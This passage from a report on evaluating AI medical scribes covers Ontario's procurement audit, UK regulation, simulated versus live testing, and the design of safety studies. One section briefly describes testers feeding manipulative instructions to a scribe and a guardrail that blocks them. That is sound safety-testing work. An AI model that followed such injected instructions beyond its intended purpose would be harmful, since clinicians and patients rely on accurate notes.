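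A stricter pass mark alone would not have been enough either. If Supply Ontario had rejected every product that recorded the wrong drug, eight would have been left, but some of those might have passed by luck. A product that gets the drug wrong in three out of ten similar consultations has a 49% chance of getting it right in two. The 12 that failed might also have been unlucky, for example if they all got the same unclear drug name wrong. Supply Ontario could have told vendors what had gone wrong and tested their products again on new recordings.

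These errors arose in testing, and the auditor examined the procurement rather than notes from live clinics, so the audit gives no reason to think that the errors stopped once doctors began using the products. Doctors review the notes in practice, but this is only a partial defence of the approvals because they miss errors in AI drafts, as the evidence from live use and from planted errors shows. OntarioMD issued guidelines on reviewing notes, but the products did not have to make doctors confirm that they had reviewed them.

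Participants in a C.D. Howe Institute working group pointed out that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025. Current versions may well be better, but the approvals still rest on the old test, which does not show that the current versions are safe.

In the Healthy Debate commentary *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, Ontario doctors who use scribes consider the hallucinations less important than the agency's reliance on unverified statements from vendors. Eleven of the 20 vendors had not submitted an outside security audit or certificate. The bias criterion required vendors to describe their processes but not to provide test results, so nobody knows whether the products work equally well for patients with different accents.

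The auditor recommended giving more weight to accuracy, security, privacy and bias, and setting a minimum score for each. The auditor also recommended requiring live demonstrations, evidence of bias testing, and software that makes doctors confirm they have reviewed each note. Supply Ontario refused to change the weights, which it considers appropriate when combined with the mandatory requirements. It agreed to set minimum scores, but cited only security and privacy as the reason. It also promised to require bias test results, to consider live demonstrations and to find out whether compulsory confirmation is feasible.

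None of the recommendations specifies how many consultations a test should include or calls for testing with real patients. Supply Ontario could follow all of them and still approve a scribe on the basis of two recordings.

### Whether a scribe is a medical device in the UK

The Ontario auditor cited the UK as an example of stronger regulation. In 2025, NHS England had told NHS organisations to use only scribes registered with the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. The UK changed its position eleven weeks after the audit was published.

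Published accounts of the rules conflict, partly because of this change. The law firm Burges Salmon describes earlier MHRA guidance under which software counted as a device if it summarised consultations and the summaries went into the patient's record. Stanciuc, writing in August 2026, reports that none of the 27 scribes in use is regulated as a device. But TORTUS, in *first AVT certified UKCA Class IIa*, advertises certification in a higher class than the NHS had required.

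The MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), published on 29 July, sets out when a scribe counts as a medical device in Great Britain. A scribe is a device if its maker intends it to suggest diagnoses or treatments, or to order tests without a clinician's approval. It is not a device if it is intended only for administrative work that a clinician then reviews, such as transcribing or summarising a consultation, drafting a letter or discharge summary, or suggesting billing or diagnostic codes for conditions that someone named aloud.

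Whether a scribe counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker gives it, including in advertising. The MHRA describes two scribes with identical functions, both of which only summarise conversations. Only one is a medical device, because its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", and a disclaimer does not cancel out such a claim.

Four of the seven scribes in the Bristol test added a diagnosis that the clinician had not proposed. Under the MHRA's guidance, an unintended output like this does not by itself give a scribe a medical purpose or change its regulatory status, but the maker should design the product to prevent it.

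So Stanciuc is right about ordinary scribes, but "none" goes too far. TORTUS was a Class I device, a class in which makers certify their own products, when it took part in an MHRA programme. The company now says it has Class IIa certification, which requires assessment by an outside organisation called an approved body. Participants in a workshop described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* worried that buyers might mistake Class I self-certification for a sign of quality. They wanted the MHRA to explain that a device's class shows how much oversight it gets and does not guarantee safety.

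*Trust Me, I Might be a Medical Device* identified 118 scribes marketed to UK clinicians in November 2025. Only nine explicitly claimed Class I status, the earlier requirement.

The change affects monitoring after a product goes on sale. Makers of scribes that count as medical devices must monitor their products in use and report serious incidents to the MHRA, but device law puts no such duty on makers of other scribes. Clinicians can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme, but according to a news report summarised by Patient Safety Learning, the scheme received only five reports about this technology in the 12 months to the beginning of May. Experts had expected more, and said that many healthcare providers did not know about the scheme or were too busy to use it.

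The same problem makes it hard to draw conclusions from Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*, which says more than 5,000 physicians are in Ontario's scribe programme, with no reported cases of patient harm.

British rules may change again. In September 2026, the MHRA published recommendations for a future regulatory framework from the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare.

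### What the NHS requires instead

Scribes that are not medical devices still have to meet NHS safety standards. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires the supplier to follow the clinical safety standard DCB0129 and the organisation using the scribe to follow DCB0160. Under DCB0160, the organisation has to appoint a clinical safety officer, list what could go wrong and explain how it will control each risk. The organisation also has to assess the effects on patients' privacy.

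The guidance tells organisations to ask suppliers how often their products make errors and omissions, and to audit notes once a scribe is in use. It also says they should collect and analyse their own monitoring data rather than rely on the supplier's. Pilots can last up to four months and must meet the same standards, so calling a project a pilot does not exempt a hospital from these checks.

NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a joint letter with the MHRA, also lists what hospital boards should have in place, including staff training, clear arrangements for reporting incidents, and contracts that let the hospital check performance when the supplier updates the AI model.

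Local monitoring can provide evidence that Ontario's test could not, because it covers the hospital's own patients and later versions of the software. But the guidance leaves organisations to define their own measures of accuracy, so one hospital might compare hundreds of notes with recordings while another asks a few clinicians whether they are satisfied. Only the first would have a useful estimate of how often the scribe makes serious errors.

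NHS England also runs a national registry of suppliers, which grew from 19 to 30 by October 2026. To join, a supplier submits documents and short demonstration videos. NHS England's *Supplier Ambient Voice Technology (AVT) Self Certified Registry* (2025) sets out the original requirements, which included a signed declaration, a document on the model's accuracy and bias, and evidence, such as case studies, that the product had benefited the NHS. A report that clinicians saved time might therefore be enough to show benefit, even if nobody had counted the errors in their notes.

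Staff check that each application is complete and give feedback on the videos. Suppliers record these videos in advance, and each lasts up to three minutes, so they give buyers less assurance than the live demonstrations the Ontario auditor wanted. The notice does not mention any test that all suppliers must take.

On 29 July, NHS England removed Class I registration from the list of things suppliers must demonstrate, although the notice's opening description still requires it. NHS England also removed evidence of post-sale monitoring from the list, but suppliers must still submit a document on performance and monitoring.

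NHS England's *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry* states that all assurance and decision-making rest with local NHS organisations, so a place on the registry is not an endorsement. A GP practice that chose a scribe because it was listed would be relying on checks that the practice was supposed to do itself.

### A simulated test compared with live use

The MHRA has direct evidence of how much a simulated test can mislead from its AI Airlock programme, in which it works with companies to find out how well existing rules suit AI products. One product in the programme was TORTUS, the scribe that Great Ormond Street Hospital studied first with actors and then in clinics.

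The company tested two safety features, first on about 490 simulated consultations and then on real ones. The first, the Shell, looks for hallucinations in a draft and removes them. The second, the Context Guardrail, blocks typed instructions that would take the scribe beyond its intended purpose, such as a request for the most likely diagnosis.

An AI model then looked for notes containing at least one unsupported statement that could affect a diagnosis, prescription or other clinical decision. The company describes its own tests in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), which gives the simulated results. The results from live use are in MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

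| Notes with at least one such statement | Simulated consultations | Real consultations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety features off | 56% | about 39% |
| Safety features on | 10% | 20% |

The safety features reduced the share of affected notes by 82% in simulation but only by about half in real use. A buyer who saw only the simulated results would have expected far fewer affected notes than there were.

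The simulation started with a higher rate because the testers had added instructions meant to manipulate the scribe. Real users rarely did this, which also explains why the Context Guardrail helped in the simulation but made no significant difference in practice. The simulation was therefore misleading about the Guardrail, though the Shell worked in both settings.

The simulated consultations also heavily over-represented infections, whereas heart and circulation problems were the largest group in real use, followed by mental health.

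With the Shell on, the conversation or the clinician's typed context supported 99.8% of a note's content in simulation and 98.9% in real use, so the unsupported share was more than five times as high in real use. Neither figure counts omissions. The company carried out all the tests itself, and the AI model that judged the statements may have made mistakes, so the gap between the two settings is more informative than the exact percentages.

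The MHRA concludes that controlled testing alone does not sufficiently reproduce real-world performance. It says manufacturers should plan from the start how they will monitor a product in use, and warns that human review may weaken over time.

Another participant, NHS England's Safe Summarisation tool, drafts discharge summaries and has a plan for such monitoring that covers changes to its instructions or underlying AI model. The plan blocks any new version that fails checks on hallucinations or completeness. Draft UK regulations would recognise plans of this kind, but only for products that an approved body oversees. They would not cover Class I devices, and the MHRA has no power over scribes that are not devices.

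### Rules elsewhere

In the United States, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed administrative support software and some patient record software from the legal definition of a medical device. Scribes that only draft notes generally go on sale without review by the Food and Drug Administration, so companies do not have to give the agency clinical evidence first. Software that analyses a patient's information to suggest a diagnosis can still be a device.

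Under European Union law, too, whether software is a medical device depends on the maker's intended purpose. Software that only stores or transmits records is not a device, but software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is usually in Class IIa or higher. It is less clear whether a scribe that condenses a consultation into a summary is a device. EU device law requires a clinical evaluation only if it is. The maker must complete the evaluation before selling the scribe, but can use existing data and does not have to run a new trial. The EU rules also apply in Northern Ireland, so a supplier cannot assume that the MHRA's July guidance covers a hospital in Belfast.

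These systems all initially depend on companies to classify their own products correctly. Yesil (2026) reports in *AI Scribes Facing Strict Medical Device Rules* that Australia's regulator examined 12 scribes and found that eight had functions that made them medical devices. None of the suppliers had registered its product as one.

The table compares the main British and Canadian routes. Only Ontario's put every product through the same recordings.

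| Route | What the supplier declares or submits | Common test for all products | Checks once in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario's approved list | Statements about security and function, and a promise that test notes are unedited | Two simulated recordings, with no minimum score for accuracy | Guidelines on reviewing notes, with no compulsory confirmation |
| NHS England's registry | Safety and privacy documents, videos, evidence of benefit, signed declaration | None listed | Left to local organisations |
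| Adoption by an NHS organisation | Supplier's safety case and evidence on accuracy | None listed | Local audits, incident reports and independent monitoring |
| MHRA Class I device | Maker's own certification | None listed | Monitoring by the maker, which must report serious incidents |
| MHRA Class IIa device | Evidence for assessment by an approved body | None listed | Monitoring by the maker, which must report serious incidents |

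## What a pilot may claim and what a safety study would need

Researchers often call a small first test a pilot, whether or not they plan a larger study. In guidance on research methods, a pilot prepares for a larger study, which has to answer the main question.

### What methods guidance says pilots are for

CONSORT is a checklist for reporting randomised trials, and more than 600 medical journals support it. *CONSORT 2010 statement* (Eldridge, Chan and colleagues, 2016) adapts it for pilot trials and defines a pilot as a study that runs all or part of a future trial on a smaller scale to find out whether researchers can and should run that trial, and how.

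Eldridge and colleagues want researchers to explain their choice of sample size and, where they can, to set criteria in advance for going ahead with the main trial. They advise against formal tests of whether the treatment works, because a pilot usually has too few participants to tell. Researchers piloting a scribe might decide to go ahead only if at least 60% of patients agree to recording. If 70 out of 100 agreed, the 95% confidence interval would be about 60% to 79%, which is precise enough for planning. However, 100 visits would be too few to give a reliable estimate of how often rare errors occur.

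The checklist also includes an item on how far a pilot's methods and findings apply to the future trial and other studies. This is a more modest kind of generalisability than applying the findings to other clinics.

The CONSORT extension formally covers only randomised pilots that prepare for a larger trial, though Eldridge and colleagues think many of its principles may apply to other pilots. Most scribe pilots are not randomised, and some may not be preparing for a larger trial. *Introducing the CONSORT extension to pilot trials* describes studies labelled "pilot" because they are small or took place at one centre, with no clear intention of a main study.

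*Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) covers the first small-scale use of an AI system on real patients. The guideline, called DECIDE-AI, applies the word "clinical" only to the observation and treatment of actual patients, not to scenario-based simulations. A test with actors is therefore not a clinical evaluation, however many doctors take part. Kerimoğlu and colleagues similarly placed Great Ormond Street's simulated clinic at the prototype stage on a nine-level scale of technological readiness.

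Vasey and colleagues expect a live early study to reveal safety problems and show how people use the system, but they consider small studies usually too weak to support firm conclusions about effectiveness. They also warn that following their guideline improves how a study is reported but does not make the study good. They wrote the guideline for software that supports clinical decisions, but *Beyond Time Saved* uses parts of it for scribes.

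### Matching claims to evidence

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| The tool runs | A few complete consultations, acted or real, from recording to saved note on the clinic's own equipment | Whether the notes are any good |
| It can fail in this way | One example, confirmed against the recording | How often it fails |
| Product A beats product B on these cases | The same recordings through known versions of both, one counting rule, and raters who do not know which product wrote each note | Whether A would win with other patients |
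| It suits this clinic | Live use by the clinic's ordinary staff with its own patients and record system, including a count of visits where they did not use it | How often serious errors reach the record |
| It is safe enough for routine use | A prospective study that checks signed notes against recordings, follows patients for harm and compares the results with usual documentation | Whether this holds at other sites or for later versions |
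| It will be safe elsewhere | Similar results from several different sites, covering the kinds of patient and visit at the new site, plus a check after it starts there | The effect of later changes to the software or the clinic |

Simulation can support the first three claims. More simulated cases strengthen those claims but do not establish safety. *SIMAX* (Bao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used AI to generate 3,388 consultations with synthetic voices for testing software that rates how doctors communicate. If a scribe documented all of them without a serious error, the zero-event formula would give an upper limit of about 1 in 1,100 on the serious error rate. That limit would apply only to further consultations from the same generator. In this set, 61% of consultations are orthopaedic, and the researchers gave each of five accents roughly a fifth of the total. Two medical students rated a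 sample of 40 for clinical realism, and the median was 3 out of 5.

To see what this means for a pilot's conclusion, suppose that six GPs tried a scribe in 24 acted consultations. One draft omitted a penicillin allergy, which the GP noticed and restored. The researchers conclude (this example is invented):

> The scribe proved accurate and safe and is ready for use throughout primary care.

Their data would support this instead:

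> Version 3.2 of the scribe produced a draft in all 24 acted consultations. One draft omitted a penicillin allergy, which the GP restored. The supplier should investigate this fault before anyone uses the scribe with patients. The researchers chose the scenarios, so the results do not show how often serious errors would occur in practice. No scenario included an interpreter, a relative or a telephone call. The next step is to test the scribe in real visits without using its notes for care.

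### Frameworks written for scribes

Several groups have proposed ways to evaluate scribes specifically. In *An evaluation framework for ambient digital scribing tools in clinical applications*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) combine human raters, automated scores, simulations and AI judges. They tried the framework on a scribe they had built, using recordings of 40 real visits. The notes were fluent and clear, but weaker on factual accuracy and on capturing new medications.

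The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an American group of health systems and technology companies, published a more detailed set of measures, the *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, in July 2026. The framework grades errors by potential harm and recommends a safety review whenever a signed note contains an error that could cause moderate to severe harm. It also recommends comparing speech recognition between groups of patients, and suggests action if the share of words a scribe gets wrong differs by more than ten percentage points.

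Some of CHAI's reference figures come from the simulated test of five scribes by Anderson and colleagues, and these figures make weak safety standards. Before a scribe goes live, CHAI wants its unedited drafts to average materially fewer than 3.0 errors with the potential for moderate to severe harm. The four commercial products in the simulated test averaged about two, so they could arguably pass.

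Another measure compares the share of *notes* containing a clinically significant error with 26.3%, the average share of key *facts* that the notes omitted or misstated. These shares are not comparable. If every note misstated one of its 20 key facts, 5% of the facts would be wrong but 100% of the notes would contain an error.

CHAI calls these figures reference points, not pass marks, and acknowledges that nobody has validated a universal threshold. Its target for signed notes is zero *known* clinically significant errors, so a hospital could meet it without checking its notes for errors. According to CHAI (2026), the scribe makers Suki and Nabla helped lead the group that wrote the framework.

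### A study that could support a claim of safety

A study of whether a scribe is safe enough for routine use would include every eligible visit at several hospitals and GP practices over a set period, so that clinicians could not reserve the scribe for easy patients. If a patient refused recording or a clinician left the scribe off, the study team would note the reason and the kind of visit. The supplier would keep the software unchanged, and the team would log the version used in each visit.

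The study also needs notes written in the usual way for comparison, because those contain errors too. Sites could start using the scribe in a random order, as practitioners did in the Wisconsin trial, and those still waiting would provide the comparison notes. The team would record visits in both groups so that reviewers could check both kinds of note against the same kind of evidence. Any effect of recording on what patients say would then be similar in both groups.

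Two clinicians independent of the supplier would listen to each recording and list the important facts before seeing any note. For visits with the scribe, they would compare this list with both the draft and the signed note. This would show which errors the treating clinician caught (in the draft only), missed (in both) or introduced (in the signed note only). The reviewers would also need to ask about examination findings and other details that nobody said aloud, or they would wrongly count these as inventions. The team would publish its rule for counting errors and its severity scale before starting, since those choices can change the error rate several times over.

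The sample needs extra visits from some groups of patients. *Beyond Time Saved* recommends that, where the local population allows, at least 30% of the visits in a study of fairness between groups should be in languages other than English. The team would report these visits separately and weight them in the overall rate by their usual share of all visits.

Following patients for harm is harder. The team could look for allergic reactions, wrong prescriptions and delayed diagnoses over the next year, and ask independent doctors whether the note contributed. But a reviewer who finds the wrong drug in a signed note has to tell the clinician at once, and the correction may prevent the injury the study was meant to count. The team could therefore also follow patients whose notes the reviewers had not checked, and listen to the recording only if something went wrong. They would need patients' consent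 to keep the recordings for at least a year.

A safety study would need an independent committee with the power to stop it. The committee might pause use of the scribe after any serious injury that a faulty note could have caused, and end the study early if serious errors were clearly more common in signed notes written with the scribe than in those written without it.

The number of visits a study needs depends on the error rate it has to rule out. Suppose that more than one serious error per 200 signed notes (0.5%) would be unacceptable, and that the scribe's true rate is 1 in 1,000. If the notes were independent, the study would need 1,260 of them. The scribe would pass if reviewers found no more than two serious errors, because the 95% upper limit on the error rate would then be just under 0.5%. This scribe would have an 87% chance of passing, whereas one with a true rate of 0.5% would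 have a 5% chance. If each clinician contributed 20 notes and the intra-cluster correlation were 0.05, the study would need about 2,460 notes from 123 clinicians.

A limit of 0.5% would be hard to meet. Physicians at Davis reported a potentially serious error in 5.3% of drafts. Clinicians would have to correct more than 90% of those drafts to bring the rate in signed notes below the limit.

Comparing the scribe with usual notes, or assessing it in a subgroup of visits, requires a larger sample. If serious errors occurred in 0.5% of usual notes and 1% of notes written with the scribe, a study would need about 9,200 notes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with the same allowance for clustering. If a tenth of the 2,460 visits involved an interpreter, finding no serious errors in those 246 visits would still leave an upper limit of 1.2% on their error rate. Meeting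 the 0.5% limit for interpreted visits alone would take about 600 such visits with no serious errors, before any allowance for clustering.

### Cost, updates and delay

Most of the effort would go into listening to recordings. If two reviewers each spent 45 minutes on a visit, 2,460 visits would take about 3,700 hours, or roughly ten weeks for ten full-time reviewers. Collecting the visits would be quicker, since many clinicians see 20 patients in a day or two. Phase 4 at Great Ormond Street covered seven times as many encounters as this study would need, so a shortage of patients is not the main obstacle.

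The supplier might still want to update the scribe before the study ended, especially during a year of follow-up. Vasey and colleagues accept changes during early evaluation if researchers make them safely and report them, but they expect the later, larger study to use a fixed version. An update would make the measured error rate out of date, but hospitals could test the new version on the study's recordings.

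Delay also has drawbacks, since scribes seem to reduce clinicians' exhaustion. *Beyond Time Saved* supports continued use, with safeguards, where organisations can demonstrate benefits locally, and warns that overly strict regulation would harm clinicians' well-being. This is a reasonable case for using a scribe before its safety is known, but the benefits do not lower the scribe's error rate. A hospital that uses a scribe on this basis should tell staff and patients that nobody has measured that rate.

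### Staged release

The main alternative is to introduce a scribe gradually and measure its errors along the way. The American Heart Association's *Pragmatic Approaches to the Evaluation and Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* recommends checking an AI system before, during and after its introduction, in proportion to the risk.

After simulated tests, a hospital could run the scribe in shadow mode. The scribe would draft notes for real visits, but clinicians would still write their own and nobody would rely on the drafts. CHAI's *Ambient AI* recommends such runs. Reviewers could compare the scribe's note and the clinician's note with the recording of each visit. A shadow run cannot show how well clinicians correct the drafts, so a small group would then have to use the scribe's drafts in practice while reviewers checked the signed notes. More departments could then join in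 random order.

A staged release counts as evidence about safety only if independent reviewers compare signed notes with recordings at each stage. Someone other than the clinician has to choose the notes at random, and the hospital has to know how many visits the notes were drawn from, how many patients refused and which version of the tool was in use.

The hospital also has to decide in advance what would make it pause. The MHRA concluded from its AI Airlock programme that thresholds should be clinically meaningful and statistically detectable. Suppose a hospital checks 50 signed notes a month. If an update raised the rate of serious errors to 5%, the next month's sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one. If the rate rose to 1%, the chance would be only 39%. A year of samples without a serious error would put an upper limit of 0.5% on the rate, but only if the software and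 the way clinicians used it had stayed the same.

Updates therefore need their own test. Before any clinician uses the new version, the hospital could run a stored set of real recordings through both the old and new versions several times each and compare the drafts. This could reveal that an update had made the scribe more likely to omit allergies, but not whether clinicians would notice the omissions. The hospital should then check more signed notes than usual for the first few weeks. CHAI warns that suppliers sometimes update their systems without announcing it, so the contract has to require notice.

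Small practices cannot do all this alone. *Beyond Time Saved* suggests that clinicians write their own brief version of about one note in 20 before reading the scribe's draft. This can expose omissions, but it relies on the clinician's memory. The paper also proposes that practices pool anonymised notes for trained raters to review. If 200 practices using the same version of a scribe each sent 15 randomly chosen notes and none contained a serious error, the upper limit on the serious error rate would be about 1 in 1,000, before allowing for similarities between notes from the same practice. The raters would also need the recordings to find omissions.
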